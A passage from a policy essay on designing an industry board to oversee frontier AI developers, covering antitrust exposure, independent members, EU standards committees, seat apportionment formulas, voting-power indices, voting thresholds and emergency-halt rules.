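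A board that loses the exemption is liable only if someone sues and shows that a particular rule restrains trade unreasonably. By the time Allensworth wrote, 13 boards were facing such suits. In Texas, for example, a telemedicine company challenged a rule requiring doctors to meet patients in person before treating them remotely.

A state can avoid the problem by putting fewer practitioners on the board or by appointing an official who actually reviews what the board does. A majority of practising dentists is a "controlling number", but the Court did not settle whether a minority with the power to block decisions is also one. That question would matter for an AI board on which industry members held fewer than half the seats but could veto appointments.

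The ruling would apply most directly to a licensing council that a state set up and filled with developers' employees. It is less relevant to the planned Standards Authority, which would be a private body with no state exemption to lose. Ordinary antitrust law already applies to agreements among its founders, which helps explain why Amodei asked for a waiver. How antitrust law treated a federal SRO would depend on what Congress wrote into its statute. The Court was judging the incentives of people who regulate their own competitors, so the ruling isn't evidence of how practitioners vote. Those incentives are at least as strong in an industry with a handful of leading firms.

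### Outsiders who can't find out what is going on

Independent members may fail because they know too little, even if they have no conflicts of interest. The best evidence comes from company boards. After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors, who do not work for the company, while other companies already had enough. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this difference to estimate how outside directors affected company performance. Because the rules forced the change, the comparison largely avoids the usual problem that struggling and healthy companies choose different boards.

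Duchin and colleagues found that the effect of adding outside directors to a company's board depended on how hard it was for outsiders to learn about the company. Adding them improved performance where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. The researchers explain that well-informed outsiders can keep managers in check, but poorly informed ones may push a company into unprofitable decisions.

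This is the strongest of the studies on cause and effect, but it has limits. The rules took effect alongside other corporate governance reforms, and companies that resisted outside directors until the law required them may not be typical. The larger problem for AI is that the study measures financial performance. Profits fall when a badly informed outsider does harm by blocking a safe, profitable model, but they also fall when an outsider does what an oversight board is meant to do and blocks a dangerous, profitable one.

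The same mechanism should still apply to AI boards. Outsiders have difficulty getting information about a frontier model because the developer controls the model, the internal test results and the incident reports. Employees also have more reason to withhold bad news from a board that outsiders control. An independent majority that sees only what the company chooses to present could end up approving whatever management recommends, or rejecting proposals more or less at random. This evidence suggests that a charter should give independent members their own technical staff and a right to see raw test results, which may matter more than one or two extra seats. The audit reports promised under the White House Accord would help directors in the same way, if the auditors are good.

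Outside directors may also quit when a company needs them most. In *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, Stulz describes work on this question with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Angie Low, and reports that this drawback of board independence is economically significant. An AI board could likewise lose its independent directors during a dispute over a dangerous model, when it needs them.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

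Europe has the closest AI example. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, formed a joint committee, JTC 21, to write it. Once the European Commission has approved one of the resulting standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

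CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) assembled one, mostly from LinkedIn. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 (16%), and civil society for 13 (9%). Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee.

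Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its report is subtitled "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards", but it discloses its method and says the list is incomplete. The Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at over 300. If there were 300, the share from companies and consultancies could be between 26% and 78%, depending on who the unidentified people are. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think its sample is skewed, but consultants have an obvious motive to advertise this kind of work online.

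The general picture is probably accurate, because people with different interests agree on it. The Commission accepted that industry is in the majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and added that civil society has more experts here than on other safety rules. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who are concerned about start-ups, also report an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association.

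The number of experts a group has on JTC 21 is a rough guide to its power, because the experts draft standards by consensus but national delegations vote on them. Corporate Europe Observatory found industry majorities in the French, British and Dutch committees that decide how their delegations will vote. A multinational can join several national committees through its local offices. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but none of them has a vote.

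One dispute suggests that a majority on a committee does not always determine its decisions. An expert who took part told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies had pushed the committee to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, said the standard fitted badly because it deals with how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. After more than a year's delay, the committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where European law required. The account relies partly on an anonymous source. If it is right, the law's requirements and the need for Commission approval limited industry's influence despite its majority, and the Standards Authority, as reported, would have neither constraint.

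In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission defended the process as transparent and pointed to the standards bodies' code of conduct, which also forbids participants from revealing who else attended a meeting. After a complaint from the campaigners, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* in AI standards. Outsiders can't test whether the companies' seats changed any particular standard unless someone publishes the membership and the votes.

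### Decisions about rare disasters

Several of the boards in these studies get some feedback, such as patients' reports of side effects or companies' published accounts. But a board overseeing frontier AI may have to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe that has never happened, and observers could learn very little from its record. Suppose one board approves models that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a worse board approves models with twice that risk. After 50 approvals, the better board has a 95% chance of a clean record and the worse board has a 90% chance, so almost any comparison of their outcomes would fail to show the difference.

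Feinstein and Hemel's sample includes one body concerned with rare catastrophes, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but they measured its members' politics, not its judgments. So the evidence that financial ties and party labels are associated with different votes comes from quite different kinds of decisions. It is little help with a board whose members disagree mainly about how likely a disaster is, since two independents with no financial ties could differ on that by a factor of a hundred.

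Researchers could test the effect of membership directly and fairly cheaply. They could write up past safety decisions, including some with flaws that testers found later, and randomly assign people to panels with different mixes of developers' employees and outsiders. Each panel would review the same files. Panels with nothing at stake might behave differently from a real board, but the results would at least show whether the mix affects how many flaws a panel catches.

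## Dividing the industry seats among developers

After a charter fixes the number of industry seats, developers of very different sizes have to divide them. The main AI bodies that companies run together give each company a seat, hold elections or sell seats through membership tiers. Legislatures commonly give each party seats in proportion to its votes, and a developer that owned most of the industry's computers would have good reason to ask for a similar rule.

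An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Developer A uses 52% of the industry's measured computing power, B uses 21%, C 13%, D 9% and E 5%. Their board has ten industry seats.

### One seat for each developer

The simplest division is one seat per company, as on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each of its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The equal split may be a custom rather than a rule, because the Forum's *Our mission* commits it only to an operating board of members' representatives. Four of the six directors worked in policy or public affairs, which suggests that their companies treat the seat more as external relations than as engineering.

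If ten seats were divided equally, each of the five hypothetical developers would get two. A would have a fifth of the seats but more than half of the computing power. C, D and E could outvote A and B by six to four, though together they have only 27% of the computing power.

Equal seats make admission important because each new member reduces the others' share of influence. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, applicants must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of funding. These conditions are sensible for a club, but they would be a problem for a body meant to restrain the whole industry, since a reckless developer would fail to meet them and stay outside.

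When the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with universities and civil society groups, began, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat, and Google and DeepMind shared one that rotated between them every year. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, so there were also six non-profit directors. Sharing a seat kept Google and DeepMind, which belonged to the same corporate group, from having two votes.

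Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, opened its company board seats to businesses that were not founders about five years later. Its *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* describes a plan to grow to 18 directors over three years, which would mean nine company seats under an equal split. The Partnership already had more than 100 partners of all kinds, too many for a seat each. Founders may have found it fairly easy to give up their seats because the directors do not decide the content of the Partnership's research. A seat on a board that approved binding safety rules would be harder to give up.

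### Electing the industry members

Thomas prefers elections because a governor who represents one company can push for rules that burden its rivals more than the company itself. A governor who needs votes from several developers has less freedom to do that.

He also worries about the size of the board. If independents outnumber industry members by two, giving each developer a seat would produce a board of 14 with six developers and 42 with twenty. Only a few companies would qualify today, so size is mainly a future problem, while the concern about self-serving rules applies from the first meeting.

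Thomas does not specify how large the membership must be before elections replace the founders' transitional seats. This number is important because founders might try to keep their seats after the transition is supposed to end.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes the MLPerf benchmarks for AI hardware and software, already elects its board. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, representatives of voting members can stand and vote in these elections. MLCommons' *Leadership* listed ten directors in December 2025, eight of them from different companies. The eight companies included large ones such as Google, Nvidia and Alibaba, but also Myrtle.ai, a specialist firm whose founder held a seat. The other two directors were a Harvard professor and the consortium's head of MLPerf. This result is mildly encouraging for small developers, though a rule against electing two people from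 one company could also have spread the seats this widely.

Higher fees at MLCommons do not always come with more voting rights. In October 2025, it charged large non-profit and government observers $90,000 a year, plus a $90,000 joining fee, and gave them no voting rights. Companies interested only in automotive benchmarks could get limited voting rights for $18,000 a year, plus an $18,000 joining fee.

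Thomas does not say how many votes each developer would have, which could matter as much as the decision to hold an election. Suppose each of the five developers has one vote for each of the ten seats, and the most popular candidates win. C, D and E could agree on ten names and take every seat. If votes were instead proportional to computing power, A could use its 52% to choose all ten governors alone.

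A proportional ballot would prevent a sweep but would mostly restore the division of seats that the election was meant to replace. If each developer had ten votes and could give several to one candidate, it could give five votes to each of two people and be sure of electing both, so every developer would again have two seats. To favor governors with broad support, a charter could require each winner to get votes from at least three developers and limit how many winners could come from one company.

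### Buying a seat

The Agentic AI Foundation supports open-source software for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Its members include large AI developers, but it sets technical standards and does not police safety. Each Platinum member gets a guaranteed seat on the foundation's governing board. Platinum membership costs $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation, the foundation's parent organisation, and $370,000 for others. Gold membership costs $200,000 or $220,000 and lets a company nominate someone for an elected seat that Gold members share. Silver members have no board seat of their own, and non-profits, universities and government bodies that join free as associates have no vote.

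Only eight companies can be Platinum members. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* showed in April 2026 that the tier was no longer available, so a ninth company could not buy a guaranteed seat. The foundation grew from 146 members in February (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*) to more than 300 by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but the number of guaranteed seats was still eight.

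The price per seat is also uneven. Nalley, an Amazon executive who chairs the governing board, named 18 new Gold members. At the lower listed price, they would pay $3.6 million in total, more than the $2.8 million from all eight Platinum members. When he wrote, Gold members had one representative on the board, an engineering executive from Shopify. Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the technical committee that reviews proposals for new projects. Companies in lower tiers have more influence in the working groups, which are open to every membership level.

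The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, gives "anchor" members a seat on its program steering committee. These members join by invitation only and pay $75,000 a year.

Fees like these would hardly distinguish among the five invented developers. Thomas says that taking part in a self-regulatory organization would cost little compared with frontier computing, and even E could presumably pay $350,000. But the price would keep out small companies and most charities. Selling seats is a reasonable way to pay for shared software, which people can decline to use, but it is much harder to defend when the buyers are the companies the board is supposed to restrain.

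### Seats in proportion to size

Dividing ten seats in exact proportion to computing power would give A 5.2 seats, B 2.1, C 1.3, D 0.9 and E 0.5. Seats cannot be split, so the charter needs an *apportionment method*, a rule that turns unequal weights into whole seats.

The D'Hondt method, which Spain uses for its lower house, divides each developer's share by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each of the ten highest results, shown in bold, gives its developer one of the ten seats.

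| Developer | ÷1 | ÷2 | ÷3 | ÷4 | ÷5 | ÷6 | ÷7 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **52** | **26** | **17.3** | **13** | **10.4** | **8.7** | 7.4 | 6 |
| B | **21** | **10.5** | 7 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | **13** | 6.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| D | **9** | 4.5 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |

Developer A takes the first two seats with quotients of 52 and 26, B takes the third with 21, and A takes the fourth with 17.3. A and C then tie at 13 and get one seat each. The last four seats go to B, A, D and A. E, with a quotient of 5, gets no seat and would get one only if the board had at least 18 industry seats.

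The Sainte-Laguë method, which Germany uses for the Bundestag, works in the same way but divides only by odd numbers.

| Developer | ÷1 | ÷3 | ÷5 | ÷7 | ÷9 | ÷11 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **52** | **17.3** | **10.4** | **7.4** | **5.8** | 4.7 | 5 |
| B | **21** | **7** | 4.2 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2 |
| C | **13** | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| D | **9** | 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
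| E | **5** | 1.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under Sainte-Laguë, E's 5 narrowly beats the 4.7 that would have given A a sixth seat. So the same five companies, with the same computers, split the seats 6-2-1-1-0 under D'Hondt and 5-2-1-1-1 under Sainte-Laguë. The method alone decides whether A holds most of the industry seats and whether E has any.

The difference comes from rounding. D'Hondt in effect sets a quota of computing power per seat and ignores any fraction left over. With a quota of 8.5%, A's share equals 6.1 seats and gets six, while E's equals 0.6 and gets none. Sainte-Laguë rounds to the nearest whole number, so it needs a higher quota of about 9.8% to fill exactly ten seats. A's share then equals 5.3 seats and gets five, while E's equals 0.51 and gets one. Ignoring fractions removes a larger part of a small developer's claim, so D'Hondt tends to favour big developers. It also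 tends to reward mergers.

### Why every formula has a flaw

People usually want an apportionment method to meet two requirements. Each developer should get its exact share rounded up or down, so that A's 5.2 becomes five or six seats, and no developer should lose a seat to a rival that has grown more slowly. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved in *Fair Representation* (1982) that no method can always meet both requirements when there are at least four developers and more than a few seats.

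The largest-remainder method always meets the rounding requirement. It gives each developer the whole-number part of its exact share, then gives the leftover seats to the developers with the largest fractions. Here, A gets five seats, B gets two and C gets one, and the last two go to D (0.9) and E (0.5).

Suppose that a year later the shares are 56%, 20.5%, 10%, 8% and 5.5%. The exact entitlements are now 5.6, 2.05, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.55, so the two leftover seats go to D and A. E loses its seat to A even though E's share has grown by 10% and A's by less than 8%.

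D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë cannot produce that result, but they can miss the exact share by a wide margin. If eight small developers with 6% each replaced B, C, D and E, A would still be entitled to 5.2 seats. D'Hondt would give A eight of the ten seats, since 52 divided by 8 is 6.5, which is more than 6. Sainte-Laguë would give A only four. The small developers would have to draw lots for the remaining seats.

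Sainte-Laguë seems the better choice of the two for an AI board that wants proportional seats, since the industry could well have one very large firm and many small ones. Largest remainder looks fairer in any single year, but if the board recalculated its seats regularly, a growing developer would eventually lose a seat to one growing more slowly.

### What to measure

The charter has to define size before anyone can apply a formula. Computing power is the obvious measure because people can count it. But developers add it in large blocks, and one that opens a data centre or signs a cloud contract may double its supply within months. If E doubled its computing power while the others stood still, under D'Hondt E would get a seat and A would drop from six to five and lose its majority. The charter would also have to say whether rented computers count towards the size of the owner or the renter,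 which matters when a few developers rent computers to their rivals.

Thomas's membership threshold also relies on computation, although he wants the supervisor to eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. A crude measure does less damage in a membership threshold than in a seat formula. Miscounting a company's chips by 10% could move a seat from one company to another, but it wouldn't change the membership of a company well above the threshold.

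Revenue figures change more slowly because customers sign contracts and accountants report revenue after it is earned. According to Thomas, Anthropic's white paper would combine financial tests to decide which companies count as frontier developers. Auditors can check revenue, but a company like Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its revenue from search advertising that uses AI. A developer that gives its models away might have a great deal of influence despite earning almost no revenue.

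User numbers come closer to measuring how many people a mistake could reach. But they can change overnight if a company adds a chatbot to a phone or search engine that people already use. They are also a poor measure of the risk from a model that has few customers but is very good at attacking computer networks.

Capability is closer to what a safety board cares about, but it changes with every major release. The Frontier Model Forum treats a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. That works as an entry test because a model either passes or fails. Dividing seats in proportion to benchmark scores is arbitrary, however, because the ratio between two scores depends on where the scale starts. If two models score 90 and 80, their developers would split the seats 53% to 47%. Subtracting the 70 points that any competent model would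 get changes the split to 67% to 33%.

Risk would be an even worse basis for dividing seats, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Giving more seats to riskier developers would reward them for being dangerous, while giving more to those that appear safer would reward hiding accidents. Risk is more useful for deciding how closely the board should examine a developer than for deciding how many votes the developer should have.

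The Agentic AI Foundation measures a member's size by the number of employees at its ultimate parent company, but only to set Silver fees, so a miscount would change what a member pays and not the makeup of the board. For companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, these fees range from $5,000 for those with fewer than 100 employees to $75,000 for those with 5,000 or more.

If a charter does use computing power to allocate seats, averaging each developer's total over two or three years would prevent one new data centre from shifting a seat from one developer to another. But the average would lag behind current computing power, so a new developer might release the most dangerous model in the industry before it had much of a claim to a seat.

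### The case against giving A the most seats

If computing power is a rough guide to capability, A probably has the most powerful models, and mistakes in their safety testing could do the most harm. Proportional seats would therefore give the most control to the developer that most needs oversight. A's governors could step aside when the board judged one of A's models, but they would still vote on the general rules. A might want those rules to be weak, or too expensive for E to follow.

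A would reply that it bears most of the cost of those rules and employs many of the people who understand large models. It could also threaten to leave a voluntary body such as the planned Standards Authority, and without A the rules would cover less than half of the industry's computing power. The argument about cost is weaker, because the people whom a failed model would harm also have a lot to lose, and a formula based on computing power gives them no seats.

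A charter could give larger developers more seats without making seats fully proportional to size. It could limit each developer to three seats, or base seats on the square root of each developer's share of computing power, which narrows the gaps between large and small companies. Developer A has 10.4 times Developer E's computing power, but the square root of its share is only 3.2 times as large.

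| Rule for the ten seats | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seats | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D'Hondt | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square roots, either method | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit of three, either method | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë give the same result if seats are allocated by the square root of computing power or if each developer is limited to three seats, so the founders don't have to choose between the two methods. The limit has the odd effect of giving B as many seats as A, even though B has less than half as much computing power. The square root is less harsh on A but still keeps it below five seats, the number at which A could block every independent candidate by itself under Thomas's appointment rule.

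## Voting rules, thresholds and vetoes

Founders could avoid rounding by giving each developer one representative, who casts one vote for every percentage point of computing power the company has. In the running example, A would then have 52 votes, B 21, C 13, D 9 and E 5. These votes are proportional to computing power, but if a decision needs 51 of them, A alone determines every outcome and the other four developers' 48 votes have no effect.

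*Voting power* is how often a member's vote can change the result, and it can differ widely from the member's share of votes. Luxembourg had one vote in the council of the original European Economic Community, where a decision needed 12. Its vote would matter only if the other countries' votes in favor totaled exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had no voting power, as Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* points out. Founders can produce a result like this by accident. Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) warns that people who revise a voting system may build in a bias they neither intend nor notice.

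### Counting decisive votes

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, proposed a way to measure this in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). List every coalition (a set of members voting yes) that has enough votes to pass a decision, then count how many of them would fail if a given member left. The *Banzhaf index* divides that member's count by the total for all members:

$$\beta_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\eta_1+\eta_2+\cdots+\eta_n}$$

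Here $\eta_i$ is the number of winning coalitions in which member $i$ is decisive, and $n$ is the number of members. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) write in *Voting Power Measurement* that Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, had published much the same idea in 1946. They add that Banzhaf's first paper gave only the raw count and that his followers converted it into shares.

With a threshold of 67, every winning coalition must include A, because the others have only 48 votes between them. A needs 15 more votes, which it can get from B alone or from C with either D or E. That gives 11 winning coalitions.

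| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose departure would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 73 | A, B |
| A, B, C | 86 | A, B |
| A, B, D | 82 | A, B |
| A, B, E | 78 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 74 | A, C, D |
| A, C, E | 70 | A, C, E |
| A, B, C, D | 95 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 91 | A |
| A, B, D, E | 87 | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 79 | A, C |
| All five | 100 | A |

A is decisive 11 times, B five times, C three times, and D and E once each. That makes 21 decisive cases, so A's index is 11/21, or 52%.

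The *Shapley-Shubik index*, from the 1954 paper, uses the order in which members join. Suppose they join a coalition one at a time in random order. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival brings the votes up to the threshold:

$$\phi_i=\sum_S \frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum covers every losing coalition $S$ that member $i$ would turn into a winning one by joining, and $t$ is the number of members already in $S$. The table gives both indices as percentages.

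| Votes needed | Index | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 67 | Banzhaf | 52 | 24 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| 67 | Shapley-Shubik | 62 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 75 | Banzhaf | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 75 | Shapley-Shubik | 50 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At a threshold of 75, C has no more power than E, although it has 13 votes to E's five. Small changes in the threshold can also shift power. At 67, A, D and E together fall one vote short. Lowering the threshold to 66 would let them win. D and E would then each be decisive in twice as many cases as before, and C's count would fall to the same number.

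A has a veto at all three thresholds because the other four have only 48 votes between them, which is short of a majority. Its index falls as the threshold rises because it becomes less able to pass its own proposals. At a threshold of 67, A could turn 11 of the 21 losing coalitions into winning ones by changing its vote. At 75, it could do so for only eight of 24. In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. He also measured a body's power to act, which is the share of possible vote combinations that pass a decision. Here, 16 of the 32 combinations pass at 51, 11 pass at 67 and eight pass at 75.

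Felsenthal and Machover warn against comparing index shares under different voting rules, because the total amount of power changes. If the five developers had to be unanimous, each would have an index of 20%, twice what E has at a threshold of 75. But E's vote would decide the result in only one of the 16 ways the other four could vote, down from two at a threshold of 75.

### What the indices assume

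The two indices can differ because they define power differently. Shapley and Shubik treated it as an expected share of a prize that the winners divide, whereas Banzhaf treated it as influence over the result. Governors who vote to allow a model's release do not divide the release among themselves, so the Banzhaf index suits a safety board better. Some evidence from company shareholders also supports it. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), Leech calculated both indices for large shareholders in British companies and compared them with what case studies and market experience suggested about who controlled such firms. The Banzhaf index fitted that evidence much better.

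Neither index considers members' preferences. The Banzhaf index assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, which makes every coalition equally likely. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this assumption against American and European election results and rejected it because large electorates produced fewer close results than random voting would.

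This also weakens one possible argument for allocating seats by square roots. Penrose argued that a nation's voting power in a world assembly should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters. Gelman and colleagues conclude that simple proportionality is basically fair and that the square-root rule gives people in large jurisdictions too little voting power. Penrose's argument also concerns populations, not computing power, so a square-root formula for developers is only a compromise between equal and proportional seats.

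Their data come from mass elections and can't show how inaccurate the index would be for a board of 22. But governors who read the same test report are unlikely to vote independently, and so are companies with financial ties. If A owned enough of B to control its vote, the pair would have 73 votes, and C, D and E would have no power at a threshold of 67.

Leech also notes that powerful shareholders often get their way through informal contact with managers, so voting records would omit much of their influence. Neither index measures the power a developer uses when it persuades staff to soften a draft rule. The indices can still help check a charter before anyone takes a seat, because they identify members whose votes can never matter and thresholds where one vote makes a large difference.

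### A published plan with a 52% member

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) puts the United States in almost exactly A's position. Several governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founding countries would have 15% between them. The rest of the equity would go to later investors and to countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own.

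Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. This is deliberate, as Forethought argues that a project can get most of the benefits of being international by giving other countries real influence over relatively few decisions. Those decisions, which include deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

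This is a strict form of *double majority*, a rule that requires a majority in each of two groups. The United States would have a veto because the other members could not reach two thirds of the votes without it. Any four other founders could also together block a decision, however few votes they held, because only five founders would be left to support it.

The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the founders' majority and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. Companies could buy equity in the project, but it would carry no votes. If they bought all 23% set aside for later investors, at most 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then hold at least 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. It could not do so if the threshold were two thirds of all equity, but the draft does not specify which total to use. Enforcement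 also counts as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

### Twelve independents and ten industry members

Most proposed AI boards would give each member one vote, but when members vote in blocs, a group's power can differ from its share of seats. On a board with 12 independent and 10 industry members where a decision needs 12 votes, an industry bloc needs only two independents to join it. The independents can pass a decision without industry votes only if all 12 agree.

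The imbalance looks even larger on the Banzhaf index. The 12 independents can vote in 4,096 ways, and a united industry group is decisive in all but 14 of them. The exceptions are the 13 in which at most one independent votes yes and the one in which all 12 do. Industry therefore has 45% of the seats but is decisive 99.7% of the time, assuming the independents vote at random. If they also voted as a bloc, industry would never be decisive.

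The independents on a real board would probably fall between these extremes, so a two-seat margin is fragile. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis reports concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, where changes in public governors' conflicts of interest could shift the board's priorities. On this board, if two independents sided with a united industry group, it would have a majority.

A larger margin helps, but not with every added seat.

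| Independent seats | Industry seats | Votes needed | Independents a united industry needs | Independents who can defect before the rest need industry votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 2 |

The first two rows fall within Thomas's margin of two or three seats, and in both a united industry group needs only two independents to win. With a margin of five, it would need three, and the independents could still act if two of them defected.

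These figures assume that everyone attends. Under FINRA's *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote*, a meeting needs a majority of the board, including at least half of the public governors, and decisions are made by majority vote at the meeting. Governors can't vote by proxy. If a board of 12 independents and ten industry members adopted this rule, it could meet with all ten industry members and only six independents. The industry members could then pass a decision on their own, since it would need only nine of the 16 votes. Requiring 12 votes regardless of attendance would prevent this.

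A double majority would require seven of the 12 independents and six of the ten industry members. Industry could no longer win a vote with the support of only two independents, but any five industry members could block a rule that all 12 independents supported. Raising the industry threshold to seven would make this worse, because four members could then block a rule. Shapley and Shubik noted that when several groups must all approve a decision, making it easier to block the decision within one group generally increases that group's share of the power.

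A better rule would require a majority of the whole board and, separately, a majority of the independents. With 15 independents and ten industry members, industry would need eight independents to pass anything, while the independents could pass a rule without industry support even if two of them voted against it. Industry could block a rule only with the help of three independents.

Recusal, where members step aside because of a conflict of interest, helps when the board is judging one company. On a board of 12 independent and 10 industry members, a majority is 12, so the independents need all their votes to pass a measure alone. If two industry members from company A step aside, a majority of the remaining 20 is 11, and the independents can lose one vote. But if the charter still requires 12 votes, the absences have the same effect as votes against restricting A. Recusal can also weaken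 the independents. If two of them had ties to A and A had no employees on the board, the split would become 10 to 10.

If one independent sides with industry and the vote ties at 11 to 11, a casting vote lets the chair break the tie. An independent chair could use it to carry the decision for the other independents, but an industry chair could use it for industry, which would then need the support of only one independent instead of two. FINRA's rule on board meetings does not provide for a casting vote. Its current chair is an industry governor, so an AI body that copied FINRA's board and added a casting vote could make it easier for industry to win.

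### When the board does nothing

A carefully chosen voting threshold can still have the wrong effect if the charter sets the wrong default for when a vote fails. Suppose a decision needs 15 of 22 votes, so any eight members can block one. If a developer needs the board's approval to release a model, eight members can prevent the release. If the developer may release the model unless the board objects, eight members can block the objection and allow the release.

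Even when a board decides by simple majority, it matters whether a model needs the board's approval for release or can be released unless the board objects. A vote of 11 to 11 blocks release under an approval rule and allows it under an objection rule. The same is true if too few members attend or the board runs out of time. An approval rule better protects the public when the board is divided or absent, but it lets developers delay a rival's product by withholding their votes. An objection rule prevents this, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the board could not agree.

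Hassabis's plan would begin with voluntary review and later require models to pass before release. During the voluntary stage, developers could presumably release a model whatever the reviewers found. If the board itself voted on whether a model had passed, members who could once have protected a release by blocking an objection would need to win a vote for it. Founders who agree to a board's seats during the voluntary stage should therefore consider how those seats would work under the later rule. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants his proposed agency to be able to block a release from its first day. That power would not settle whether a developer could release a model while officials were deciding.

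Under Thomas's proposal, new board members would take their seats unless the supervisor vetoed them, but new rules would need the supervisor's approval. If the supervisor were understaffed or leaderless, the board would therefore continue to fill its seats but could not put any new rule into effect.

### Matching the threshold to the decision

An emergency halt should be easy to start and hard to prolong. A mistaken halt costs a developer some days of revenue, while the harm from a missed danger may be irreversible. Suppose each of 12 independents has a 40% chance of recognising a real danger from an early report and a 10% chance of seeing a danger when there is none. If any three can order a halt, they will do so 92% of the time when the danger is real and 11% of the time when there is none. If a halt needs seven of them, they will almost never halt in error, but they will catch a real danger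 only 16% of the time. The difference between the two rules would be smaller in practice because members who read the same report tend to make the same mistakes.

A sensible charter might let any three independent members order a two-week halt and require a majority of the board to extend it. Excluding industry members from ordering the initial halt would stop companies from using halts against their competitors. Hassabis's body could coordinate a slowdown in development if reviewers found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Forethought's design would also make stopping easier than starting. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, but decrypting the model's weights would require two thirds of the founders.

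Routine standards need a lower voting threshold than their importance might suggest. On a new board, blocking a standard usually means having no standard at all, which benefits those who would have to comply. Later, a high threshold would make it hard to replace old tests that developers had learned to pass without making their models safer. A majority of the whole board, including a majority of its independent members, seems about right.

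Changes to the charter should require a higher threshold because they can alter the seats themselves. On a board with 12 independent and 10 industry members, a two-thirds threshold is 15 votes, which all ten industry members and five independents could supply. Also requiring a majority of each group would stop either one from changing the charter with only a few votes from the other. But it would also let five industry members block changes to an outdated charter. At the International Monetary Fund, one large country can block some decisions alone because they need 85% of the votes.

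## Who appoints members, for how long, and who can remove them

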